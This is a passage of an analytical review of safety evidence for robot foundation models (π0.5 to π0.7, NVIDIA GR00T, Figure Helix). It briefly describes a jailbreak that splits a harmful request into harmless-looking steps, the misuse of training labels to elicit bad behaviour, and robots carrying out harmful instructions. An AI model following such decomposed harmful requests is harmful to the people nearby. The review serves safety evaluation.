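$$\pi_\theta(a,\hat\ell \mid o,\ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o,\hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o,\ell).$$

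The first factor on the right does not contain $\ell$, so once the model has written the subtask, the movements depend only on that text and on what the robot senses.

Writing subtasks as text before moving has both an advantage and a drawback for semantic safety. If somebody tells the robot to season the soup with bleach, the model might write "pick up the bottle" and then "pour it into the pot". A separate program could compare each line with the original request and stop the robot before it moves, which is much easier than inferring the robot's next action from joint angles. A developer could also train the model to write "stop" as a subtask. Black and colleagues use the text to name subtasks and answer questions about images. But if the request isn't blocked at the text stage, the movement stage receives only "pick up the bottle", which is harmless on its own.

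### How π\*0.6 learns from interventions

Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π0.6, which has a larger backbone and accepts more varied prompts. *π0.7* cites the model card that the company issued for π0.6 in 2025. The company then adapted π0.6 to learn from practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the method, called RECAP, in *π*0.6*. They run the robot on a task and label each run by its outcome. An expert may watch and take over by teleoperation when the robot makes a mistake. They then train a second network, the value function, to estimate how far the robot is from finishing, and use those estimates to mark for the main model which of its past actions helped.

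The measure of whether an action helped is its advantage. If $r$ is the reward at each step and $V(o)$ the value function's estimate, the advantage over $N$ steps is

$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose, for example, that the robot loses one point per step and the value function estimates 400 more steps to success, so $V(o_t) = -400$. Fifty steps later, it estimates 300. The advantage is $-50 - 300 + 400 = 50$, because the robot spent 50 steps and came 100 steps closer to finishing. During training, each action has a label that says whether its advantage was good or bad, and the robot can later run with the label set to good.

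Suppose the robot saved those steps by sweeping a mug off the counter. The value function that Amin and colleagues describe estimates time to success, so if losing the mug doesn't affect whether the task succeeds, the advantage is still 50 and training encourages the sweep. A developer could subtract points for collisions or breakages, but somebody would have to detect them and decide how many points to subtract.

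Amin and colleagues use human interventions as training data, because each takeover shows the model how to correct a mistake. A safety report would instead treat the number of interventions as a result. The expert decides when to take over, and may well do so just before something breaks, which makes these recordings a promising source of safety data. But unless the expert notes the reason, nothing in the training set distinguishes a takeover to straighten a sleeve from one to keep hot coffee off somebody's hand.

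Trial and error is also an awkward way to teach a robot to avoid rare injuries, because nobody would let it scald people until it learned to pour carefully. The method suits tasks like folding towels, where dropping one does no harm.

The method clearly improves reliability. Amin and colleagues report that it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Their robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Long runs are better evidence of reliability than a few short ones because more can go wrong in them, but they don't show what the arm does when a customer reaches for the cup early.

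### "Mistake: false"

π0.7, a model of about 5 billion parameters, comes closest in the series to an explicit instruction to avoid errors. Developers normally filter bad runs out of their training data because a model that imitates everything will imitate the fumbles too. For *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence kept the bad runs and labelled them. The data include failed demonstrations, runs by earlier models and recordings of human interventions, as well as what π\*0.6 did while it was learning.

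The labels give the length of the run (rounded to increments of 500), a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given segment, such as failing to grasp an object or doing the wrong subtask. The company takes the lengths from the recordings, and people add the scores and mistake labels by hand. The model learns which movements go with which labels.

When the robot runs, the prompt always asks for quality 5 and contains the words "Mistake: false". It also asks for a run length at the 15th percentile for the task, which means faster than about 85% of the recorded runs. For the most dexterous tasks, Physical Intelligence strengthens the effect of the labels. The model works out how to refine a movement both with the labels, $g_{\text{with}}$, and without them, $g_{\text{without}}$, and then exaggerates the difference:

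$$g = g_{\text{with}} + \beta\,(g_{\text{with}} - g_{\text{without}}), \qquad \beta \in \{1.3,\ 1.7,\ 2.2\}.$$

The labels work well for their purpose. In one experiment, the company sorted its laundry demonstrations by quality and speed and trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Models without labels could get worse as poorer demonstrations were added, while models with labels kept improving. In a second comparison, removing the labels from π0.7 lowered its performance on all four tasks, most visibly its throughput. Fewer fumbles should mean fewer dropped objects, so some of the improvement is also a gain in physical safety.

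But by this definition, a mistake is a failure to do the task, such as dropping a sponge on the way to the sink. If the task were to pour bleach into soup and the robot did it on the first try without spilling any, an annotator who followed the definition would label the run "Mistake: false" and might give it a 5 for quality.

Physical Intelligence could add a label for harm, but it would need examples of harmful runs. Failed runs are plentiful because robots fail often and the company keeps the recordings. Harmful runs are rare, since operators have no reason to put a screwdriver in a toaster, so someone would have to stage them. A label also changes only how the robot does a task. "Harm: false" might teach it to carry a knife with the blade pointing down, but it would not help with the bleach instruction, which the robot has to decline because there is no harmless way to carry it out.

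A model that has learned what bad runs look like can presumably reproduce them if the prompt sets the same labels to "Quality: 1" and "Mistake: true". Physical Intelligence always set the mistake label to false, so the paper has no results on this. Anyone who offers the model to customers has a good reason to lock these labels.

The request for speed may shorten a run just by reducing the robot's hesitation. But if it makes the arm itself move faster, a 20% increase in speed means the arm hits with 44% more energy in a collision.

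### Dishes in the trash

Physical Intelligence's Reverse Bussing test is the π0.7 experiment most relevant to refusal, although the company designed it for another purpose. Bussing a table means clearing it. In the training data, the robot often puts trash in a trash bin and dishes in a bussing bin, and never does the reverse. A model trained on such data can learn to ignore instructions, because it can predict the next action from the scene alone. To check whether π0.7 had this problem, the company told the robot to put trash in the bussing bin and dishes in the trash bin.

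There are 12 objects on the table. The robot earns a point for each of the seven plates, cups, bowls or utensils it puts in the trash, and a point for each of the five other items, such as foil and chip bags, it puts in the dish bin.

| What the robot does | Points out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Throws away every dish and puts all the trash in the dish bin | 12 |
| Moves the trash as told but leaves the dishes alone | 5 |
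| Ignores the instruction and sorts everything as usual | 0 |
| Drops everything on the floor | 0 |
| Declines and leaves everything where it is | 0 |

π0.7 scored well above π0.5 and π0.6, and Physical Intelligence concludes that it pays enough attention to instructions to overcome the habits in its data.

This is a good test of instruction following, which is itself important for safety. If someone says "leave that pan, it's hot", a robot that clears pans by habit will pick it up anyway. There is also nothing terrible about throwing away plates. The owner may be getting rid of chipped ones, and a robot that argued about it would be annoying, so π0.7 shouldn't be marked down for obeying here.

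The paper's tests give credit only for following instructions, and none requires the robot to decline one. A model that falls back on habits from its training data has some accidental protection. The data contain no power banks in ovens, so the model will tend not to put one there, even if asked. Physical Intelligence deliberately made its model less dependent on such habits, so something else has to recognise the instructions a robot should not follow. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, VLAs that improved at safe tasks also completed more unsafe ones, which suggests that the ability to decline won't appear by itself.

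In a second test, Reverse Fridge to Microwave, the robot must take food from the microwave and put it in the fridge, again the opposite of what its training data shows. For this task, π0.7 needed a separate image model, which generates a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The robot then moves to match the picture. The image model generates a new picture whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed.

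These pictures would be another convenient place for a safety check. A program that can recognise hazards, such as a power bank on a hot surface, could inspect each picture before the robot acts on it. The check would have to be quick, or the robot would have to wait, because the arm keeps moving during the 1.25 seconds it takes to generate a picture on four high-end processors. Physical Intelligence describes no such check on the pictures or the written subtasks.

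π0.7 also makes it easy to break a task into steps. A person can coach it through the sweet-potato task, which it could not finish alone, with lines such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The company then trains another model on the coaching so that it can give the steps by itself. A jailbreak that splits a harmful request into innocent-looking steps would therefore look just like ordinary coaching. A tester could use the toaster oven from the paper's bagel task, with a dummy in place of the power bank, and see whether the robot ever stops on the way to turning the knob.

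### A knife on a lanyard

The paper's few signs of physical precaution are in the appendix on scoring. In one task, the robot slices a zucchini with a knife attached to a lanyard. It earns one point for picking up the knife correctly, one for cutting thin, even slices and one for "safely returning the knife" to the right side of the cutting board. In another task, it drives through a self-closing door, and one of the three points is for not bumping into the doorway. A box counts as built only if it has no major damage. When the robot sets a table, it can lose a point for "critically incorrect" placements, which is the only deduction in the appendix.

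Physical Intelligence doesn't explain the knife's lanyard, but it presumably keeps the knife from falling off the table or flying out of the gripper. If so, someone considered the danger of a dropped blade and found a cheap, sensible precaution. A safety card would list the lanyard as a mitigation, because a customer who reads only that the robot can slice a zucchini has no reason to tie the knife down.

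The scoring also doesn't separate safety failures from other failures. Two points out of three on the zucchini task could mean that the slices were uneven or that the robot left the knife somewhere dangerous, and the paper's chart averages these together. Whoever scored the runs must have noted which points the robot missed, so there is probably a record of how many runs had a badly placed knife.

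Between the model and the motors, Physical Intelligence uses what it calls a simple PD controller. Such a controller pushes each joint towards its commanded position $q^*$ with a torque of roughly

$$\text{torque} = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint's actual position, $\dot q$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed settings. If a person's arm blocks the robot while the commanded position moves on, the gap $q^* - q$ grows and the robot pushes harder, until it reaches a motor limit or some other safeguard steps in. The arms may well have such safeguards built in. The paper describes none, and it does not give the controller's settings.

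The time between plans also matters here. π0 planned again after 0.8 seconds of commands on two of its arm types and after 0.5 seconds on the other robots. π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 commands from each chunk, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of its robots because they run at 50 commands a second. The UR5e, an industrial arm much heavier than the others, runs at 20 commands a second, so it goes the longest without a new plan, at 0.75 or 1.25 seconds.

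π0.7 can also drive the UR5e through tasks that it learned only on lighter robots. To fold a shirt, human operators on the light robot tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, the model grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arm better. This is an impressive result, and Physical Intelligence hopes that it will spare people the work of recording demonstrations on heavy industrial arms. It also means that a safety assessor cannot predict how the heavy arm will move by watching the demonstrations. They would have to test it on that arm.

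### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The clearest limitation stated in *π0.7* is a lower success rate on unfamiliar tasks or robots. The paper reports success rates that are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, but 60 to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or for familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot.

This is useful, but a customer can't easily tell whether to expect the 90% or the 60% on a particular task. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that its dataset is now so large and varied that even the company has trouble determining which tasks are really new. A related skill may be in the data under another name.

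Physical Intelligence's most careful comparison is the shirt-folding test on a pair of UR5e arms. The company recruited ten teleoperators from the most experienced 2% of its operators, with an average of about 375 hours of experience. Neither they nor the model had folded a shirt with these arms before. Each operator made three attempts without a warm-up.

| | Success rate | Task progress | Number of trials |
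|---|---|---|---|
| Ten teleoperators | 80.6% | 90.9% | 30 |
| π0.7, with generated pictures | 80% | 85.6% | Not given |

Physical Intelligence describes the robot's 80% success rate and the human rate of 80.6% as comparable. They may be, but it is hard to tell without the robot's trial count. If the robot made ten attempts, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%; with 30 attempts, the range would be about 63% to 90%. The human figure also doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 30, since 24 would give 80% and 25 would give 83.3%. There may have been an extra trial, or the company may have averaged the results differently. The discrepancy is small, but π0's "ten trials per task" was easier to check.

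Even with perfect numbers, the comparison would measure only skill. Only a perfect score of 6 counts as success, so a slightly crooked fold is a failure, and most of the failures may have been harmless. The test also did not measure the teleoperators' ability to notice somebody leaning over the table and stop.

### Robots in laundromats and warehouses

Some of these models already run on robots that do work for paying customers. Physical Intelligence (2026) published a post in February in which two partners, Weave and Ultra, describe their experience with π0.6. Weave's robots fold laundry in businesses around San Francisco, and the company is developing them for homes. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses across the United States.

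Ultra reports that one robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If Ultra measures autonomy as a share of working time, as Weave does, a person would have been in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra's charts include 95% confidence intervals. Weave reports that adding its own data to the model's training cut interventions per load of laundry by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. These two reports are the closest the series comes to outside testing, although both firms are Physical Intelligence's partners and were writing on its site.

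The post also gives the clearest account of how people keep these robots working. Weave and Ultra both have remote staff who take over when the model gets stuck. Weave's specialists step in to get "presentable final folds", and Ultra's make sure that orders are correct. Recordings of Ultra's interventions help train the next model. These interventions are a form of quality control, and the post contains nothing about safety. It reports how often a person had to help fold a shirt, but not whether anyone ever had to stop a robot from hitting something.

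Remote staff also create a privacy risk because they need to see a fold to correct it, presumably through the robot's cameras. This is unlikely to bother anyone much in a warehouse, but in a home a stranger may be looking into the bedroom. Weave already folds laundry for customers in homes as well as laundromats, and the post does not explain what its specialists can see or when.

A remote operator cannot replace an emergency stop either. The video has to reach the operator, who has to notice the danger and send a command back. If that takes one second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second will travel a metre before it begins to brake. If the connection drops, the command will not arrive.

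## Model cards: NVIDIA's GR00T N1 series

Unlike Physical Intelligence's papers, NVIDIA's model cards for its GR00T N1 series list uses for which the models are unfit, because the card format has a place for them. The series has four main versions: N1, N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7. The cards warn against using the models where protective functions have to work, but they contain no success rates, collision counts or refusal tests. Most of the evidence about the models is in a long research paper on N1 and a web post on N1.5.

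| Item | N1, paper | N1 to N1.7, model cards |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and limits | Mainly short tabletop tasks | Not for uses that require functional safety; weaker in changing surroundings |
| Training or design against harm | None | Guardrails left to the user |
| Refusal of harmful instructions | None | None |
| Success rates | Usually 10 trials per task on robots, 100 in simulation | No figures |
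| Kinds and severity of failure | Partial scores; a few failures described | Hitting objects listed as a metric, without results |
| Tests near people or under misuse | None | None; people in the lab judged the robot's runs |
| Outside testing | None | None, although outside groups have tested GR00T models |
| Conditions for release | None | Licence terms; N1.7 adds a call for users to test the whole system |

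### The tests of N1

*GR00T N1* (2025) reports tests of the model in simulation and on the GR-1, a humanoid robot made by Fourier. The robot did 13 tabletop tasks, such as moving a cucumber into a basket, pouring screws out of a mesh cup and handing a cup to a second robot. After post-training on all the demonstrations for each task, N1 had an average success rate of 76.8%, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, an earlier method of learning from demonstrations. With a tenth of the data, N1 averaged 42.6%.

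NVIDIA calls these figures success rates, but they include partial credit. In one test, N1 scored 11.5 out of 15 because the robot earned half a point when it grasped the right object but failed to place it. In the machinery-packing test, NVIDIA counted the objects placed in the bin over five 30-second runs. The robot placed 14 of 25 parts and tools, for a score of 56%. The score does not show whether the other 11 were on the floor or still on the table when time ran out.

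N1 scored lower with unfamiliar objects, averaging 72% on the pick-and-place tasks compared with 92% for objects it had seen in training. Its score for moving an object from a plate to a bowl fell from 100% to 40%. A robot maker who tests only with objects from the training demonstrations will therefore underestimate how often the robot drops or misplaces things.

The simulated scores are probably a little too high. NVIDIA ran 100 trials per task and kept the best score among the last five saved versions of the model. Suppose all five versions have a true success rate of 50%. The standard deviation of each score is then

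$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points, and the best of five scores will on average be about 6 points too high. The effect is smaller if NVIDIA chose the best version for a whole set of tasks at once. The procedure comes from an existing benchmark and is fine for ranking models, but a customer runs only one version and should expect somewhat more failures.

The paper's limitations section covers short tasks and the difficulty of generating training videos that obey the laws of physics, but does not discuss people near the robot. NVIDIA had a commercial language model invent new instructions for those videos and told it to consider only physically feasible ones. A further check picked out videos that didn't match their instructions. Neither check concerned harm, and one of the example videos shows a robot putting a hot glue gun in a dog bowl. This is harmless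 if the glue gun is unplugged, but the same checks would also let through a video with a plugged-in one.

### Choosing the right fruit

NVIDIA's post *GR00T N1.5* (June 2025) describes a simple test of whether a robot follows instructions. Two fruits lie on a table, and the GR-1 is told which one to put on a plate. N1 followed the instruction 46.6% of the time, about as often as if it had picked a fruit at random. N1.5 followed it 93.3% of the time, and its overall success rate was 83.0%, up from 43.3% for N1. NVIDIA does not give the number of trials.

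A refusal test on N1 would have shown little, because when a robot picks up the wrong bottle half the time, its failure to carry out a harmful instruction is not evidence of refusal. The lack of such a test in March 2025 is therefore understandable. By June, the model followed simple instructions often enough to make one worthwhile.

N1.5 was still unreliable with unfamiliar objects and actions. It succeeded only 15% of the time with ten new objects, and 38.3% of the time on 12 tasks involving actions it had learned only from generated videos. A refusal test would therefore have to use objects and actions the robot can handle, or failures could be mistaken for refusals.

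### The functional-safety disclaimer

The N1 card already contains the main warning in the series, describing N1 as "not tested or intended for use in mission critical applications that require functional safety" (NVIDIA, 2025). Anyone who uses it in such applications does so at their own risk and has "sole responsibility", which includes adding "needed guardrails or safety mechanisms".

To meet functional-safety requirements in a factory, for example, an engineer may have to show that a robot arm stops when somebody walks through a light curtain, and that it stops if a wire breaks. According to the disclaimer, a robot maker should not count GR00T as a protective function. The maker can't assume that training on videos of many people will make the model steer around them. The robot needs a separate system that can stop the arm whatever the model commands.

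This advice is useful and candid, but its scope is unclear. People usually call a system mission critical when its failure would halt an important operation. A home robot that serves tea would hardly count, yet it can scald someone. NVIDIA uses plainer wording on its *Safety & Security* page for a model that generates and reasons about physical scenes. The company calls that model "not a safety-certified component" and says it has not designed or tested it for uses where failure "could result in injury, death, or catastrophic damage", which would clearly include serving hot tea.

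The disclaimer also doesn't describe the guardrails. A robot maker would want to know how fast the arm moved in NVIDIA's tests, what it carried, which failures occurred and whether people had to stay out of reach. Without this information, the maker has to discover the model's dangerous behaviors itself, even if NVIDIA's staff have already seen them.

For N1.6, NVIDIA's *Explainability* page repeats the disclaimer twice and lists three risks: poor performance in "highly dynamic environments", difficulties at particular customer sites, and limited support for some robots. Its examples of changing surroundings are furniture, objects and lighting, but do not include people. NVIDIA suggests collecting data with moving obstacles and training the model further. This could help, but it would not give the maker a measured collision rate.

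Besides the success rate, the same page lists as metrics whether the robot's movement is smooth and natural and whether it avoids hitting other objects, but it gives no results. NVIDIA answers "Yes" to whether the model has met "prescribed quality standards" but does not name the standards.

### Human observers in the lab

The N1 card briefly describes the tests on real robots. The robots packed groceries and did industrial work that involved handing objects to each other, and the tests were evaluated "by human observers in the lab". The N1.7 card uses the same phrase and adds tests with unfamiliar objects. In simulation, software measured the success rate.

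Human judgement is a sensible way to decide whether a movement looks natural, and an observer may notice a near miss that software would overlook. But NVIDIA doesn't report how many people watched, what they counted as a hit, or how often they had to intervene. The observers were there to judge the robot, so their presence isn't evidence of testing near people. Nothing in the cards suggests that anyone reached into the robot's path to see whether it would stop. The observers could have recorded collisions and emergency stops on the same score sheet as successes.

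### From N1 to N1.7

| Version | Use stated in the main card | Safety text in the main card |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Research, development and company use under NVIDIA's licence | Functional-safety disclaimer and three risks |
| N1.5 | "ready for non-commercial use" | A general paragraph on responsibility and a reference to a separate safety page |
| N1.6 | The same groups of users, under a non-commercial licence | The same paragraph, with links to separate pages |
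| N1.7 | "ready for commercial/non-commercial use" | The same paragraph, users' responsibility for guardrails, and advice on testing |

The disclaimer became harder to find in NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B*, the main card for N1.6, where it appears only on linked pages. The card links to four pages, on explainability, bias, safety and security, and privacy. However, its April 2026 file list has no bias page, and the privacy page is only 551 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph. A bias page for a robot model could cover, for example, whether the model responds as reliably to a dark-skinned hand as to a light-skinned one.

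In November 2025, the NVIDIA download page for N1 had a one-sentence description and no safety text, so some people who downloaded the model may never have seen the disclaimer. A fuller card on another site included the disclaimer, but its release-date field still contained placeholders such as "[URL]".

NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B* states that N1.5 was for non-commercial use, but N1.7 has a commercial licence. NVIDIA's forum announcement, *EARLY ACCESS*, tells people who have tried GR00T in research that the release "removes the licensing barrier for moving to deployment". NVIDIA's release post promotes production use "today" in material handling, packaging and inspection.

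The N1.7 card also places more responsibility on users. It recommends the V-model, an engineering method that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing, from components to the whole system. It makes users responsible for the model's inputs and outputs and for adding guardrails before deployment. As the permitted uses grew, NVIDIA wrote more about what customers should test, but the card still has no test results. "Factory-floor ready" can be a fair description if the rest of the robot system provides the safety functions, but the release post doesn't mention that condition.

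The card is much more detailed about computing speed. NVIDIA timed N1.7 in 27 combinations of hardware and software, and the step from camera image to new commands took between 27.9 and 342.8 milliseconds. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels about 3 centimetres during the shortest delay and 34 during the longest. The published timings are useful for safety because robot makers can design around a known delay.

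### NVIDIA's safety page for a language model

NVIDIA also makes language models, which allows a comparison within one company. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is a multimodal model for customer service, media and document work. The table compares NVIDIA's safety page for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, from a copy on the code-hosting site GitCode, with NVIDIA's *Safety & Security* page for GR00T N1.6.

| Field | GR00T N1.6 | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
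|---|---|---|
| Applications | Machinery and robotics, from single arms to humanoids | Customer service, media, and documents in healthcare and finance |
| Life-critical use | Functional-safety disclaimer | "Not Applicable" |
| Illegal or harmful content in training data | No such field | Checks in 13 categories, with a pass mark; human review of responses on suicide and self-harm |
| Other harmful data | No such field | Data filtering, four named safety test suites, security training and an over-refusal test |
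| Use restrictions | Licence | Licence |
| Access to models and data | Limited to staff who need it | The same wording |
| Responsible data handling | No such field | Scans for illegal and harmful content; continued monitoring |

The four test suites are AEGIS v2, Garak, RTVLM and VLGuard. Garak automatically probes language models for weaknesses, while VLGuard tests models that also take images. On an earlier version of AEGIS, the model has to score at least 95% overall, with no failures in the category of sexual content involving minors. NVIDIA does not give Nemotron's actual scores on this page. Other researchers can still run the named tests themselves, and they know what score NVIDIA required, whereas the robot page gives them nothing comparable to repeat.

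Part of the difference comes from the forms NVIDIA uses. Its *Safety & Security* page for an older chat model built on Llama 3.1 is as short as the one for GR00T, and it uses a similar short form for a model that plays video games. The comparison shows that NVIDIA already knows how to write a more detailed page, but it doesn't prove that the company takes chatbots more seriously than robots.

Most of Nemotron's tests would make little sense for GR00T's output, a list of motor commands. But GR00T also takes written instructions, and NVIDIA could test how it responds to harmful ones. A robot version of the AEGIS requirement might limit the share of harmful instructions that the robot may carry out in each of Chen and colleagues' seven hazard categories. For the worst categories, such as injury to a person, the limit could be zero.

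### A model without a fixed robot

NVIDIA has a good reason to leave much of the safety work to others. At launch, NVIDIA (2025) described N1 as "fully customizable" and offered it to robot developers worldwide. The same model might control a light tabletop arm or a heavy humanoid. Stopping distance, contact force and the risk of falling depend on the machine, so NVIDIA cannot certify robots that other developers have yet to build. It sells safety components for complete robots separately, through its Halos platform.

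N1's post-training results strengthen this case. Before post-training, N1 could pick up an apple on its left, pass it to its right hand and put it in a basket. After post-training on demonstrations that used only the right hand, it failed at this task. If NVIDIA trained the base model to decline harmful instructions, a customer might erase that behaviour just as easily by post-training it on a few hundred harmless demonstrations.

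The fact that customers adapt GR00T N1 to their own robots is mainly a reason for NVIDIA not to certify the finished robot. NVIDIA had a fixed robot, the GR-1, in its own laboratory and could have counted collisions there. Some semantic hazards hardly depend on the robot's body, since bleach in soup is dangerous whichever robot pours it. NVIDIA also tests Nemotron for harmful behaviour, even though customers can adapt that model and build it into products NVIDIA never sees. Testing a base model cannot guarantee how the adapted model will behave, but it gives customers a baseline and a test to repeat after post-training.

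The missing tests wouldn't need dangerous experiments either, because the simulated kitchens in the N1 paper already contain stoves and microwaves. With 300 demonstrations per task, N1 turned on a stove in 55.9% of trials and moved an object from the counter to the stove in 23.5%. NVIDIA could add paired scenes like those of Chen and colleagues, with a saucepan in one and a power bank in the other, and record whether the robot reached for the power bank.

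NVIDIA has also released models for a single robot and task. *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026) is the card for a version of N1.7 trained on 402 demonstrations to pick up an apple and put it down with a Unitree G1 humanoid. NVIDIA evaluated the model on the physical robot, but the card gives neither a success rate nor the number of times the robot hit something. The model is for only one robot, so the variety of robots cannot explain these omissions.

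Naming the robot makes it easier to state limits. Robocurve's *GR00T N1.7*, a card for another adapted version, gives the intended use as research with a particular pair of YAM arms, three cameras and three families of tasks (moving blocks, packing boxes and plugging in charging cables). Any other robot is out of scope without further training. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7*, a card for a surgical robot version, is also specific, and its exclusion is clear even to readers who don't know what functional safety means. It describes the model as "ready for commercial use" but not intended for clinical deployment or patient care.

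NVIDIA's framework for assessing AI risk can rate a component without a finished machine. It gives the example of a perception module for an automated vehicle, which keeps a raised risk level of MR3 even if its perception is perfect and the vehicle has backup systems. The level depends on what the component is for. NVIDIA could rate GR00T in the same way, but the N1.6 safety page has no such rating.

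The lack of a fixed robot will be an even weaker excuse for future versions. In 2026, NVIDIA announced its own reference humanoid, a Unitree H2 Plus body with specified hands, sensors and computer. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026), it is nearly 6 feet tall, weighs 150 pounds, can lift 7 kilograms with one arm in normal use and has an emergency stop on its remote control. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Reveals Open Humanoid Robot Platform for Academic Research* adds that NVIDIA will use the design to develop future GR00T models.

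With this robot, NVIDIA could publish contact forces and the effect of pressing the emergency stop while the robot stands with a load. The arm's joints produce up to 120 newton-metres of torque. At a reach of 0.6 metres, that corresponds to roughly

$$F = \frac{120\ \text{N m}}{0.6\ \text{m}} = 200\ \text{N},$$

before allowing for the weight of the arm and whatever it carries. This is only a rough calculation, and a force sensor would give a better answer in an afternoon.

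GR00T 2 makes such tests more urgent. According to Infobae, robots running it lit matches, and NVIDIA says that Foxconn already uses it to automate server manufacturing. The model does not yet process direct touch data, so it may not detect that it is pressing on someone's hand unless the contact shows up in camera images or joint readings. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* reports that GR00T 2, combined with a reasoning model, plugged five chargers into sockets in all 20 trials.

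The reasoning model divides a task into steps, so it could also refuse the task before the robot begins. It is too slow to serve as an emergency stop, because the robot averaged more than seven seconds between decisions when sorting rubbish. Before releasing the weights, NVIDIA could run a simple refusal test by asking the match-lighting robot to hold the lit match to a paper towel, with a fire extinguisher nearby, and reporting how often it complies.

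## Company posts and demonstrations: Figure's Helix and Tesla's Optimus

Company posts lack the fields for risks and limits that make a thin answer easy to notice in NVIDIA's model cards, so a post can omit safety without a visible gap. Figure and Tesla build the humanoids that their models control, so they could measure falls, stopping distances and contact forces on their own machines. Unlike NVIDIA, they cannot argue that they don't know which robot the model will run on.

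Figure AI's *Helix*, published on 20 February 2025, introduced a VLA for the upper body of a humanoid. In November 2025, the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* described 11 months at a car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The company's *Introducing Helix 02*, published about a year after *Helix*, extended the model to the whole body.

| Item | Helix and Helix 02 posts | BMW post |
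|---|---|---|
| Hazards and limits | None | No hazards to people; the forearm was the weakest part |
| Training or design against harm | A network for balance; fingertip sensors for a careful grip | Simpler wrist electronics, for reliability |
| Refusal of harmful instructions | None | None |
| Success rates | None; "thousands" of objects picked up | Targets and totals, without the rates achieved |
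| Kinds and severity of failure | None | Forearm failures, without a count |
| Tests near people or under misuse | None; two robots work side by side | None |
| Outside testing | None | None, although the robot worked at a customer's plant |
| Conditions for release | None | Performance targets only |

### "Pick up anything"

Helix has two networks. The larger one, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes the result to a network of 80 million parameters, which updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of teleoperation.

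Helix's fast updates could help with physical safety. A robot that updates its commands every 5 milliseconds can in principle react to a hand in its path much sooner than one that carries out half a second of commands before updating. Helix's training determines whether it would pull back, and Figure AI describes no trials with people. The closest demonstration is a video in which two robots put groceries away together and adjust to each other's movements.

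The post's boldest claim is that a robot running Helix can pick up "virtually any small household object" on command. In support, Figure reports that its robots handled thousands of unfamiliar items in clutter during systematic testing, including glassware, toys, tools and clothing. The company kept every object from the training data out of its tests, which makes the claim more credible.

But Figure doesn't say how many attempts the robots made. If they picked up 2,000 items in 2,100 attempts, they succeeded about 95% of the time, and "virtually any" is a fair summary. The post is equally consistent with 4,000 attempts, which would mean they failed half the time. Figure also doesn't report what happened to the glassware in the failed attempts.

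Figure also calls Helix "immediately ready for commercial deployment" because it runs on low-power processors inside the robot. Running onboard is an advantage, including for safety, because the robot doesn't lose its controller when a network connection drops. But this is a narrow basis for calling a model ready, especially when Figure describes the home in the same post as the hardest place for a robot to work.

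Figure's method of labelling data makes it unlikely that Helix would learn to refuse. Another model processes each clip from the robot's cameras and generates the instruction that would have led to the action in it, so every instruction in the dataset is paired with a robot carrying it out. If Figure staged a clip in which someone asks the robot to put bleach in the soup and the robot stays still, the labelling model would probably generate "stand still" from the video, and the harmful request would be missing from the data.

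Helix also lacks the readable subtasks of π0.5. Its larger network sends the smaller one a list of numbers, which a separate safety program could not easily check. Figure could still screen the user's instruction before it reaches the model. Helix already outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which helps the robot end one task and start another. Figure could add a similar output to signal that a task should be refused, but would need examples of such tasks to train it.

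### Sixty-one actions in a row

Helix 02 adds a third network, with 10 million parameters, that keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to its joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

According to Figure AI, this network ensures that the robot executes every motion "smoothly, safely, and stably". The post doesn't mention safety anywhere else, and no fall counts or force measurements support the claim. With enough time, an engineer could read the 109,504 lines of hand-written code that the network replaced to find out what the code does when the robot trips. A learned network has to be tested instead, so fall counts matter more after the change.

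In the main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher over four minutes while walking around a full-sized kitchen. With both hands occupied, it pushes a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with a foot. Figure counts 61 actions and reports that nobody intervened or controlled the robot remotely. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* gives the same numbers, but describes the company's video rather than an independent test.

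A single run like this is better evidence than it may seem, because so many things have to go right. If each action succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a complete run is

$$P(\text{complete run}) = p^{61}.$$

If the video shows the robot's only attempt, $p$ is probably at least 95%, because a less reliable robot would finish fewer than one run in twenty. If the company chose the video from many attempts, the evidence is much weaker.

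| Success rate per action | Chance of completing one run | Chance of at least one complete run in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 95% | 4.4% | 59% |
| 99% | 54% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

A robot that gets 95% of its actions right would make about three mistakes in a 61-action run. In a kitchen, that could mean three broken plates per dishwasher load. In 20 attempts, the same robot would have a better than even chance of completing at least one run without a mistake. Figure doesn't report how many attempts it made, so its video could show a very good robot or a mediocre one's best run out of many. This calculation is rough because Figure says the robot recovers from some errors during the run.

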